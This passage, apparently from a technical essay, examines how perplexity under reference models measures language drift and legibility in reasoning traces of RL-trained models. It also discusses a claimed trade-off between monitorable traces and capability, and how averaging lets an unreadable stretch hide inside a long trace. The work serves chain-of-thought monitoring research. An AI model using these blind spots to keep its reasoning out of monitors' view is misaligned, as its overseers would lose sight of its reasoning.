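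These figures are illustrative, but entropy does tend to fall. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an output entropy of 0.47 for the base model and 0.22 for the trained one, both at a temperature of 0.6. They had to raise the trained model's temperature to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also found that traces from Qwen-2.5-7B-Base became steadily less varied in wording, logic and meaning under two training algorithms.

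A rise in divergence doesn't prove that the prose is worse either. Suppose the base model begins a certain kind of sentence in two ways, equally often, and after training the policy always uses the first. At that choice, the entropy falls from 0.69 nats to zero, the divergence rises from zero to 0.69, and the average surprisal doesn't change. Every sentence still begins in a way the base model often would. Even a developer who can calculate the divergence has to read the traces to find out whether it comes from less varied phrasing or stranger language.

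### Drift measured in the other direction

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for problem $x$. This averages over human writing, so a policy incurs a large penalty when it seldom produces something people often write. Perplexity reflects $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$, which averages over the policy's writing, so the penalty is largest when the policy often writes something the reference model considers unlikely.

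The two can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose there are two common ways to word a step and one bizarre way, and that the reference model matches people exactly:

| Writer | Common wordings | Bizarre wording | Language drift (nats) | Divergence reflected in perplexity (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.5% and 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Narrow policy | 98% and 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 | 2.10 |
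| Erratic policy | 35% and 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 6.51 |

By Sullivan and Koller's definition, the narrow policy has drifted five times as far as the erratic one. On perplexity, the narrow policy scores the same as people, while the erratic policy scores much worse. A person would probably have more trouble reading the erratic policy's traces, so perplexity is the better warning of that problem. Sullivan and Koller's definition is better at detecting lost variety.

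Nguyen and colleagues measured something close to both directions of the divergence. They scored the policy's traces with the base model, which reflects the direction that perplexity uses. They also scored the base model's responses with the policy, which reflects the opposite direction, with the base model in place of people. Because the base model did not change, the rising perplexity of its responses suggests that the divergence from the base model to the policy was rising. The policy was therefore drifting, in Sullivan and Koller's sense, from its own starting point while its ordinary score improved.

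Developers usually restrain drift by penalizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_b$ is the base model. Perplexity reflects divergence in this same direction, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that the penalty does little to stop a policy from abandoning responses that the base model would give. They replaced it with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi)$ and also trained only on problems for which the policy's most probable response was wrong. The policy kept more variety than under GRPO, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the new penalty from that of the problem selection.

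Comparing the drift of two policies doesn't require computing the human distribution. The entropy of human writing cancels, leaving

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi_1)-\mathrm{LD}(\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,(z,y)\sim P}\left[\log\pi_2(z,y\mid x)-\log\pi_1(z,y\mid x)\right]$$

A researcher could estimate this by scoring human solutions with both policies. The result would depend on whose solutions were used, and a policy fine-tuned on similar solutions would have an advantage.

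### What the theorems establish

In their first theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift. They mix the starting model with a policy that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. As that policy's share of the mixture approaches 100 percent, the reward never falls below its starting value, but all other traces become vanishingly rare, so the divergence grows without limit.

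The same argument would work if the policy always wrote the trace people are most likely to write, because every other human trace would still disappear. Drift in this sense could therefore be unlimited even if the policy wrote one conventional textbook solution per problem, with excellent perplexity. Drift also rises slowly as strange text becomes more common. If the starting model keeps a 1 percent share of the mixture, so that about 99 percent of traces are bizarre, drift exceeds its starting value by at most 4.6 nats over the whole trace.

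The second theorem gives supervised fine-tuning a finite limit, which depends on how much more probable a text can be in human writing than in the training data. For long texts that ratio, and therefore the limit, can be enormous. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run may drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem states that, for any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher maximum reward. A policy with the maximum possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct, but people sometimes give other answers, so the divergence is infinite. Mixing a little of this policy into any other raises the reward. They take this to mean that preventing drift during training must limit performance, and suggest that it may be impossible to make traces easier to monitor without reducing capability.

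The proof doesn't fully support that suggestion. As Sullivan and Koller concede, all the drift in the theorem can come from the answers, with the wording of the traces unchanged. Suppose that people answer a problem correctly 90 percent of the time, whatever trace they write, and that a policy writes the same traces but answers correctly 99.99 percent of the time. Its drift is only about 0.6 nats, and its traces have the same perplexity as human ones. Sullivan and Koller reply that, on problems people usually get wrong, a policy that wrote human traces and then gave correct answers would have changed what those traces mean. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a useful gain in reward requires.

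DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek found that penalizing this made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance. The result is imperfect evidence about drift, since bilingual people also mix languages.

### Three small models on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly when a task is new to the model. If the base model can already do the task, training only has to make the right behavior more common, which need not change the language much. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with the base models Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, using five random seeds for each method.

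To measure legibility, they cut each trace at 10 percent intervals, from 0 to 90 percent of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models then tried to guess the policy's answer from the part that remained, without seeing the problem. The table gives the area between the two training methods' legibility curves. Negative values mean that traces were less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

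| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of base model, first answer (%) | 6 | 2 | 41 |
| Accuracy of base model, last answer (%) | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) | 23 | 12 | 79 |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning (%) | 32 | 24 | 63 |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

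The base models have two accuracies because they often kept generating text after answering. They generated another question and answered that too, and the reward counted only the last answer. The two figures cover separate cases and can be added together, which shows that Qwen already reached a correct answer about 61 percent of the time. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma reached a correct answer only 8 and 3 percent of the time, so they had to learn much more, and only their traces became less legible.

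Sullivan and Koller also replaced the three readers with other runs of the same model trained by the same method. Among the best checkpoints, the difference was −0.17 for Llama, −0.09 for Gemma and +0.56 for Qwen. They conclude that the Llama and Gemma runs each drifted in their own direction, so even a model trained on the same task might not be able to monitor another's reasoning. The readers differ in ability as well as language, but the differences had the same signs when the researchers matched the methods for accuracy.

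The pattern fits their hypothesis, but three small models and one dataset can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in much more than their familiarity with the task. The comparison also uses supervised fine-tuning as its baseline. Qwen's traces were about as legible as those of its supervised counterpart, but their legibility may still have changed from the base model's. The baseline may also have had an advantage, because it imitated published GSM8K solutions, which may have been in the readers' training data.

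Yue and colleagues calculated perplexity for a larger model in the same Qwen2.5 family, trained on GSM8K and another set of mathematics problems. Their low scores, like Sullivan and Koller's result, suggest that Qwen's training mostly strengthened existing behavior. But if the model's language hardly drifted, the scores can't show that perplexity would have detected drift.

The main results in *Reasoning with Sampling* and *SAGE* also come from Qwen models, and Qwen models may be unusual. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) trained several models with rewards for incorrect answers and used the models being trained to measure perplexity. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math's perplexity rose for the full text but fell for the answer alone, while both rose for Llama and OLMo. The study attributes the difference to answers that Qwen had memorized. Because the scoring model changed during training, these figures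 aren't comparable with scores from a fixed reference model, but they are another reason not to generalize from Qwen to other model families.

A better test would score the Llama and Gemma traces with the original versions of those models and report the scores alongside the legibility results. Sullivan and Koller did not report perplexity, but their examples suggest that perplexity could miss the drift. In a problem about a $100 grooming session, the trained Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100," confusing the price of the grooming with the price of the dog. The trained Gemma model wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row. Both examples use common words and numbers from the problem, and the second copy of the Gemma sentence would be especially easy for a reference model to predict.

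## How the choice of reference model changes the score

Two reference models can give the same trace very different scores. If $p$ is the policy and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the reference models, the policy's entropy is part of both averages and cancels in the difference:

$$H(p,q_1)-H(p,q_2)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_1)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_2)$$

Changing the reference model therefore changes only the mismatch. Each kind of model has learned from different text, so its score answers a different question:

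| Reference model | Question its score answers | Main weakness as a measure of naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own base model | How far are the traces from what this model wrote before training? | Odd habits that the base model already had count as normal |
| An unrelated base model | How predictable is the trace to a model of text in general? | The answer depends on what its training data included |
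| An instruction-tuned model | How close is the trace to an assistant's reply? | It tends to penalize varied prose |
| An n-gram model of a chosen corpus | Do the trace's short word sequences resemble that corpus? | It ignores everything beyond the last few tokens |
| A student model | Could this student have written the trace? | The answer depends on the student's ability |

### The policy's own base model or an unrelated one

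Yue and colleagues used the policy's own base model as the reference, as *SAGE* did. This was the right choice for their question, which was whether the base model could already have produced the trained policy's reasoning.

The base model is a doubtful standard of naturalness, because its habits count as normal. Suppose one base model writes in full sentences and another in clipped notes, and training changes neither style. Each trained policy would score well under its own base model, although the clipped notes are much harder to read.

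Scoring both policies with an unrelated base model puts them on the same scale. But a base model from the same developer as one of the policies may share much of that policy's training text, which would give the policy an advantage.

A reference model can give another model's text a better score than its own. Its average surprisal on its own unaltered output equals its entropy, which might be 0.9 nats per token. If another model's text has an entropy of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.3 from the reference model, the average surprisal on that text is their sum, 0.7.

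### Instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on example replies, and often on ratings of its own replies. The model's probabilities therefore reflect how an assistant should answer, which may differ from what people write.

This training also tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations. The earlier toy model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If tuning squares those probabilities and rescales them, text that follows the original probabilities averages 1.96 bits per word instead of 1.75, while text that repeats the most likely word averages 0.46 bits instead of 1. The advantage of the repetitive text doubles, from 0.75 to 1.5 bits per word. Real tuning changes more than the sharpness of the probabilities, but a base model is the safer choice for catching traces that have become too predictable.

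### An n-gram model of a chosen corpus

An evaluator can also choose a body of text as the standard and train a small model on it. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) did this in *CCNet* to find good text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For each of 48 languages, they trained a 5-gram model on Wikipedia to predict each token from the previous four. They then scored the web text with these models and divided it into three equal groups by perplexity.

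A low score here means that the text resembles Wikipedia, but the ranking also gave some indication of quality. Journalism and other well-written text fell in the lowest-perplexity group, while lists of keywords had high perplexity. Word representations trained on the lowest-perplexity third of the English text scored 77.9 on a word-analogy test, compared with 62.0 for the highest third.

Wenzek and colleagues scored web text by its perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. Some valid text landed in the worst-scoring group because its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, including blog comments that resembled speech and specialist forums full of jargon. They decided not to discard anything based on the score. Reasoning traces often combine speech-like phrasing with jargon, and may put "wait, no, that can't be right" next to a technical term. Such a trace would probably have high perplexity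 under a Wikipedia model even if a mathematician thinking aloud would say the same thing.

An n-gram model has one advantage over a neural reference model. Its probabilities depend only on the last few tokens, so it can't use earlier parts of the trace to predict later ones. A second copy of a sentence has almost the same surprisal as the first, so repetition no longer earns a large reward. An undefined private term should also stay surprising each time it appears in a new phrase.

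An n-gram model uses only the few preceding tokens, so its score can't take into account the problem or a contradiction between one paragraph and the next. Nonsense that is locally fluent could therefore score well. An n-gram score is most useful beside a neural one, to check whether copying explains a low perplexity under the neural model.

### A student model

In distillation, developers train a smaller model, the student, on reasoning written by a stronger model, the teacher. Some use the student as the reference model to choose traces it can learn from. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) collect the student's wrong solutions and ask the teacher for several corrections. They discard corrections with the wrong final answer, then score the rest with the student.

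Each correction keeps the part of the student's solution before its first error and continues from there. Let $u$ be the part kept, $c$ the continuation, and $W$ the first eight sentences of the continuation. With $\pi_S$ as the student, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i=1}^{|W|}\log \pi_S(c_i\mid x,u,c_{<i})$$

where $|W|$ is the number of tokens in those sentences. This is the negative logarithm of their perplexity, so the highest score belongs to the correction with the lowest perplexity. Zhu and colleagues leave out the later sentences because the student usually finds them easy once the error is behind it, whichever correction it is reading. In a full average, these easy sentences would dilute the few that matter.

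They call a trace "reachable" if the student could plausibly have generated it, but they acknowledge that their score, an average over tokens, is not a calibrated estimate of the trace's probability. The score is better suited to ranking corrections of the same error than to deciding whether any of them is within the student's ability.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a sentence's score depends on the model that scores it. The study used distilled models' responses to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The teacher, the original student and the distilled model each assigned a probability to every sentence in the same context. This probability was the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities, which is 1 divided by the sentence's perplexity.

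All three models gave some sentences almost the same probability. The teacher gave others a much higher probability than the original student did, and Liu and colleagues attribute these sentences to the teacher. They were most common near the start of a response, where the distilled model was often analyzing the question and planning its next steps. These sentences would score as less natural with the original student as the reference model than with the teacher.

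The two studies also select training data in opposite ways. Zhu and colleagues prefer corrections to which the student already assigns high probability, whereas Liu and colleagues prefer traces with more sentences to which the teacher assigns much higher probability than the student does. Liu and colleagues reason that the student has yet to learn these sentences, and they report better results from this selection with several teachers and students. Low perplexity under a student therefore means that a trace is familiar to that student, which may be an advantage or may mean that the student has little to learn from it. It is an even poorer guide to whether a person would find the trace natural, because a weak student can assign low probability to a clear argument that is beyond its ability.

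### The effect of size

Larger models usually predict text better, so their perplexities are lower. The reading-time studies found that this improvement is largest for names and specialized terms, so a larger model should lower the perplexity of a trace full of named theorems more than that of a trace in everyday words. This uneven reduction can affect comparisons between traces.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, tested how far scores vary with size. They had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write reasoning for AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Four instruction-tuned Llama models then scored the same traces:

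| Scoring model | Average perplexity, correct traces | Average perplexity, incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 1.56 | 1.42 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the scores are similar enough to support comparing perplexity across models, which they do elsewhere in the paper with each model scoring its own traces. The range of 1.42 to 1.96 looks narrow partly because both values are close to the minimum perplexity of 1. They correspond to about 0.35 and 0.67 nats per token, so the smallest model's average surprisal on the incorrect traces was almost twice the largest model's.

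Which traces are more predictable also depends on the model. Incorrect traces had higher perplexity than correct ones under the smallest model, but lower perplexity under the other three. Two models in the same family would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether incorrect reasoning reads less naturally.

Closer agreement between the four scorers would still have proved little, because they all come from one developer and have been tuned as assistants, so they probably learned from similar text and make similar mistakes. One of the four wrote the traces, and it gave them the lowest perplexity in both columns. A convincing test would need base models from several developers and traces from a policy unrelated to any of them.

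#### Evidence from data filtering

Research on filtering training data gives more evidence about the effect of the reference model's size. Researchers score a large collection of documents with a reference model, keep those in some range of perplexity, and train a new model on them. If the new model improves, the reference model's ranking must carry some useful information.

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared reference models with 124 million to 52 billion parameters. The best model trained on data selected with the largest reference model had 2.2 percent lower perplexity on held-out web text than the best model trained on data selected with the smallest. Even a small reference model can be useful, though. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a 125-million-parameter model to select data that raised a 3-billion-parameter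 model's average score on 33 question-answering tasks by up to 2.04 points.

The researchers measured success differently, which helps reconcile these results. Marion and colleagues relied mainly on held-out perplexity, which Ankner and colleagues found can be misleading. In one of their comparisons, filtering worsened a model's held-out perplexity from 7.83 to 8.51 but raised its average task score from 13.73 to 15.62. A small improvement in held-out perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the larger reference model ranks documents better.

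A reference model needs enough training to tell documents apart. Marion and colleagues also tried early versions of a 124-million-parameter model. After the model had seen 14 percent of its training data, the choice of perplexity range made little difference to the results, so its scores were not very informative. After 55 percent, its scores worked about as well as those of the fully trained model.

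These experiments measured how useful text is for training, not how natural it is, and text can be useful for training without being pleasant to read. They show that a small model can rank text informatively, but not that a reader would rank it the same way. They also don't support treating the lowest perplexity as best. Marion and colleagues got their worst results when they kept the lowest-perplexity documents and their best when they kept those in the middle.

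### Training mixture and language

The text a reference model was trained on can matter as much as the model's size. Ankner and colleagues used two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. For each, they trained a reference model on one random part and scored the rest. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and legal text. About 16 percent of it comes from general web pages, compared with about 81 percent of Dolma.

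Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, while keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma. The same perplexity rank therefore means different things in different collections, and a cutoff chosen with one reference model may not suit another model.

Filtering the Pile in this way cut the shares of biomedical papers, physics and mathematics papers, and code by at least a factor of three. Since half the collection remained, a source whose share fell to a third lost about five-sixths of its text, all of which must have had below-median perplexity. Under a Wikipedia model, however, specialist jargon was among the worst-scoring text. A technical trace could therefore look very predictable or very strange depending on whether the reference model was trained on similar material.

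Ankner and colleagues distinguish two uses of perplexity, which help explain why the score depends on the reference model. Perplexity under a model trained on a small, carefully chosen corpus measures whether new text belongs with that corpus, while perplexity under a model trained on a random part of the collection being scored is closer to a measure of how difficult each document is to predict. An evaluator who wants to know whether a trace resembles textbook prose needs the first kind of model, and should say which textbooks it was trained on.

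Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages. Wenzek and colleagues had 534 million units of English text to train on but only 12 million of Gujarati. They found that the distribution of perplexities varied greatly between languages, and suspected that this reflected the amount of training text rather than the quality of the web pages, so they set separate thresholds for each language. A Gujarati trace with a higher perplexity than an English one therefore isn't necessarily less natural.

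Policies sometimes switch languages in the middle of a trace, as R1-Zero did. A reference model trained almost entirely on English would assign high surprisal to the whole passage in the new language. A multilingual model would assign high surprisal to the switch but could predict the rest of the passage well. If the first token after the switch has a surprisal of 12 bits and the next 99 average 2 bits, the passage averages only 2.1 bits. As a measure of reading difficulty, the multilingual model's score would be too low for someone who reads only English, and the English model's score would be too high for a bilingual reader. A language detector would identify the switch more reliably than either score.

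### Memorized text

Language models can memorize some passages almost word for word, which gives those passages very low surprisal. The detector Binoculars classified the US Constitution as machine-written for this reason. A new trace can't have been in the reference model's training data, but it may contain a famous proof or a published solution that was. Such a passage lowers the perplexity of the whole trace.

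Marion and colleagues used a simple test for memorization that an evaluator could adapt. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage, let it continue with its most probable tokens, and counted how many of the next 32 matched the original exactly. With $\hat z$ as the model's continuation, the score is

$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbf{1}\left[z_{32+i}=\hat z_{32+i}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A score near 1 suggests memorization, although a repetitive or conventional passage could also produce it. The test would miss a solution that the model remembers in slightly different words.

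Memorization can distort the human baseline even more than it distorts the trace's score. Suppose an evaluator sets a target band from published solutions to old competition problems, and the reference model was trained on many copies of those solutions. The solutions' perplexity will be unusually low, so a new, readable trace may fall above the band. Human solutions published after the reference model's training ended would give a fairer comparison.

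### Machine reasoning in the training data

Recent training data may also contain reasoning traces written by other models. Since DeepSeek published R1 in 2025, several groups have released large collections of problems with machine-written reasoning. Liu and colleagues list projects from Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Tencent, among others. Developers may add these collections to pretraining data deliberately, and web crawls could pick them up by accident. A base model from 2025 or 2026 is therefore not necessarily a model of human writing, even if its developer never trained it to follow instructions.

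Only a small share is needed to change the scores. Suppose that a share $w$ of the training documents comes from a machine source $m$ and the rest from a human source $h$. An ideal reference model would give a trace the probability $q(z)=(1-w)\,h(z)+w\,m(z)$, which is at least $w\,m(z)$. Taking logarithms,

$$-\log_2 q(z)\le-\log_2 m(z)+\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

If machine traces make up 1 percent of the documents, the last term is about 6.6 bits for the entire trace, or less than 0.01 bits per token over 1,000 tokens. If a model of human writing alone averages 4 bits per token on a machine trace and a model of machine traces averages 2, the mixed model averages at most about 2.01. Its perplexity is then about 4, compared with 16 for the human-only model.

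This works because the opening of the trace is enough to identify its source, and the ideal model then predicts the rest as machine writing. A real model will probably learn a rare source less thoroughly, so the effect should be weaker in practice. But the bound shows why an evaluator shouldn't dismiss machine traces just because they are a tiny part of the mixture. If language drift produces habits that many reasoning models share, a reference model trained on text with those habits may assign them low perplexity.

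### Using an older reference model

A reference model trained on data from before reasoning models avoids this problem. But older models tend to be weaker, especially on technical text, so much of a trace's surprisal may come from mathematics that the model predicts poorly. The score would then partly reflect the subject rather than the prose.

A model trained on the Pile could be a reasonable compromise. The dataset dates from 2020, well before R1, and includes scientific papers, code and mathematics exercises. Its web pages may contain some machine-written text, but not the long reasoning traces that became common later. GPT-2 is a weaker choice for long traces because its context window is short.

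It would be more informative to score the trace with an older and a newer model and compare the change with the change for human text on the same subject. Let $z$ be the trace, $y_h$ a human solution, and $s$ the average surprisal in bits per byte, which allows for the models' different tokenizers. Then

$$\Delta=\left[s_{\text{old}}(z)-s_{\text{new}}(z)\right]-\left[s_{\text{old}}(y_h)-s_{\text{new}}(y_h)\right]$$

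Suppose moving to the newer model reduces the surprisal of the human solution from 1.0 to 0.7 bits per byte and that of the trace from 1.1 to 0.5. Then $\Delta$ is 0.3 bits per byte. Better mathematics should help the newer model predict both texts, so the larger drop on the trace would be a reason to suspect that the model has learned from machine reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that a newer model makes better use of a long context, which would help it more with a repetitive trace than with a concise solution. Human text with false starts and corrections, such as a transcript of someone solving a problem aloud, would be a better comparison than a polished answer.

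### Combining several reference models

Averaging scores over several models might reduce the effect of each model's quirks. Marion and colleagues ran a limited test of this with a score other than perplexity, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the token that came next. They averaged it over ten models that differed only in their random initialization. The best filtered data was no better than with a single model, but the overall pattern of results looked more like that of larger, fully trained models.

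Those ten models shared the same design and training data, so averaging could remove only the effects of chance. Unrelated models should help more, but only to the extent that their errors differ. If $K$ models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\rho\right]$$

Averaging the scores from five reference models cuts the error variance by 80 percent if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 16 percent if the correlation is 0.8. Neural language models learn from overlapping web text, and many of them tend to copy earlier text, so their errors are probably well correlated. Averaging wouldn't stop a trace that repeats itself in a loop from scoring well.

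When several reference models are used, the score also depends on how their results are averaged. Suppose one model gives a trace a total surprisal of 1,000 bits and another gives it 3,000. Averaging the surprisals gives 2,000 bits. Averaging the probabilities and then converting back to surprisal gives 1,001 bits, because the smaller probability adds almost nothing to the average. With the second method, a single model that had learned from machine traces could determine the score.

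Averaging surprisals across models gives more weight to models whose scores vary widely. An evaluator can correct this by scoring the same set of human texts with every model, then subtracting each model's average score on those texts from its score for the trace and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores on those texts. The result shows how unusual the trace is for each model compared with the human texts.

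These separate results are worth keeping even if the evaluator also reports an average. If a trace has low perplexity under its own base model and recent models but high perplexity under an older one, shared habits of machine writing are a plausible cause. If it has low perplexity under all the neural models but high perplexity under an n-gram model, copying or a private vocabulary is more likely, though an unusual subject could have the same effect. Comparing the scores sentence by sentence, as Liu and colleagues did, would show a human reader which passages to check first.

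## How trace length changes the average

Surprisal is never negative, so a trace's total surprisal grows as the trace gets longer. Perplexity uses the average per token, but averaging doesn't remove every effect of length. Later tokens have more text before them, which usually makes them easier to predict. A long trace can therefore have lower perplexity than a short one written in the same way.

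### Why later tokens are easier to predict

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's average surprisal falls roughly as a power law in the token's position in the context. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes the trend for language as a power law plus a constant, so surprisal eventually levels off. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also assumes that the entropy of the next token falls toward a floor as the model uses more of the preceding text.

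A curve of this shape gives the average surprisal at position $t$ as

$$s(t)=s_\infty+c\,t^{-\alpha}$$

With $s_\infty=0.5$ nats, $c=3$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a 1,000-token trace has a total surprisal of 685 nats and a perplexity of 1.98, while a 10,000-token trace has a total surprisal of 5,596 nats and a perplexity of 1.75. If training made a policy's traces ten times longer and changed nothing else, its score would improve by 12 percent. The high surprisal at early positions may also partly explain why short passages scored so badly in the Wikipedia test by Wang and colleagues.

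The benefit of extra context depends on the word and the model. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) gave GPT-2 and GPT-J different amounts of context for the same tokens. Average surprisal had mostly settled by 16 to 64 tokens of context, but GPT-J's surprisal on proper nouns kept falling well beyond that. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three newer models and found that perplexity kept falling as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, each doubling of the context made over 40 percent of tokens more predictable.

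A reasoning trace's average perplexity can fall as the trace gets longer, partly because it reuses its own results. *Distilling Reasoning into Student LLMs* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) describes a trace that calculates (2457 − 1)/2 = 1228 and later refers back to the result. The scoring model gave the result's first digit a probability of 71 percent in the calculation and 99.99 percent in the later reference. Repeated phrasing also became more predictable, with the probability of "come" in "divisors come in pairs" rising from 27 percent on first use to 51 percent on the second.

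A fall in surprisal along a trace may not come from context. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) points out that comparing positions reveals the use of context only if the text is equally hard to predict at every position, and its dataset achieves this by randomly rotating each sequence. A reasoning trace may open by interpreting the problem and end by restating the answer, which is much easier to predict. An evaluator can separate the effect of context from the effect of easier text by scoring the same tokens with more and less of the preceding trace.

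### How a long trace hides an unreadable passage

Consider a 20,000-token trace in which 19,900 tokens average 0.5 nats and an unreadable stretch of 100 tokens averages 8 nats. The average over the whole trace is

$$\frac{19{,}900\times0.5+100\times8}{20{,}000}=0.5375\text{ nats}$$

The perplexity is 1.71, compared with 1.65 if the whole trace averaged 0.5 nats. The stretch alone has a perplexity of about 2,980.

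In a 1,000-token trace, the same stretch would raise the perplexity from 1.65 to 3.49. The penalty for an unreadable passage therefore depends on how much ordinary text surrounds it. Slightly more predictable text elsewhere can also cancel the penalty. If the other 19,900 tokens averaged 0.46 nats instead of 0.5, the long trace would have slightly lower perplexity than a fully readable trace that averaged 0.5.

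### When the trace exceeds the model's context

Some models accept input longer than they can handle, but their probabilities are then useless. *Giraffe* (2023) reports that perplexity "does blow up" on such input. A trace that exceeds the reference model's context therefore has to be scored in pieces.

Splitting a trace into disjoint blocks leaves the first tokens of each block with almost no context. With the curve above and blocks of 1,000 tokens, the first 20 tokens of a block average 1.64 nats and the last 20 about 0.6. The 10,000-token trace would have a perplexity of 1.98 instead of 1.75. The higher surprisal at the start of each block comes from the cut and doesn't indicate worse writing.

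A sliding window avoids most of these cold starts. The window moves forward $d$ tokens at a time, a distance called the stride, and the model scores only the new tokens, using the rest as context. With a window of $W$ tokens, every token after the first window has at least $W-d$ tokens of context.

Smaller strides give tokens more context but take more computation. For a 20,000-token trace and a 4,096-token window, disjoint blocks need 5 passes through the model. A stride of 1,024 needs 17 passes and gives every token after the first window at least 3,072 tokens of context. A stride of 1 needs 15,905 passes. Hugging Face recommends a stride larger than 1 as a compromise.

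Disjoint blocks can make comparisons between traces of different lengths fairer than giving every token as much context as possible, because no token gets more than one block of context. Under the same curve, a 1,000-token trace and a 10,000-token trace both have a perplexity of 1.98 when the blocks are 1,000 tokens long. For such comparisons, the evaluator must use the same window and stride for every trace and report both settings.

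### Why averages misjudge long-context ability

Researchers found a related problem when they used perplexity to test whether models could understand long documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that three groups found no correlation between a model's perplexity on long texts and how well it understood them. One of their studies, *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, suggests that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information.

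Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, attribute the problem to averaging perplexity over all tokens. They used LongEval, a test in which a model has to retrieve a value from earlier in a long text. Most of the expected response is a set phrase that follows directly from the question, and only the value requires distant context. As the prompt grew from about 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the value's tokens correlated strongly with the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens had almost no correlation with it.

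Ordinary documents have no labeled answers, so Fang and colleagues look for tokens that distant context makes easier to predict. They subtract each token's log-probability given a short context from its log-probability given all the preceding text, much like the comparison suggested earlier for finding private vocabulary. They count a token as key if this difference is large and the token's probability given the full context is reasonably high. On LongEval, these two conditions identified answer tokens with up to 98.2 percent accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens had a difference above 2 nats.

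LongPPL is perplexity over the key tokens alone. One fixed model selects the tokens, and then each model under test scores them. LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, while ordinary perplexity had almost none.

Later studies have adopted the measure but found limits. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used a short context of 4,096 tokens, and only 1.42 percent of tokens qualified as key tokens, few enough that the estimate can be unstable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skipped texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their scores were sometimes extremely large. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) pooled the surprisals of the key tokens from all its documents before exponentiating, which keeps a single document with few key tokens from dominating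 the result.

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), LongPPL did worse than ordinary perplexity at ranking styles of chain of thought with the model Gemma-3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, and two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. The paper suggests that its chains were too short for a long-context correction to help.

These studies rate models rather than texts, but they support the point that an average can hide a small set of important tokens. LongPPL would still be a poor way to find unreadable passages, because it discards tokens that remain hard to predict with full context. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* uses a cutoff of 2 nats, which would remove most of the 8-nat stretch in the example.

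### Scores that keep a bad passage visible

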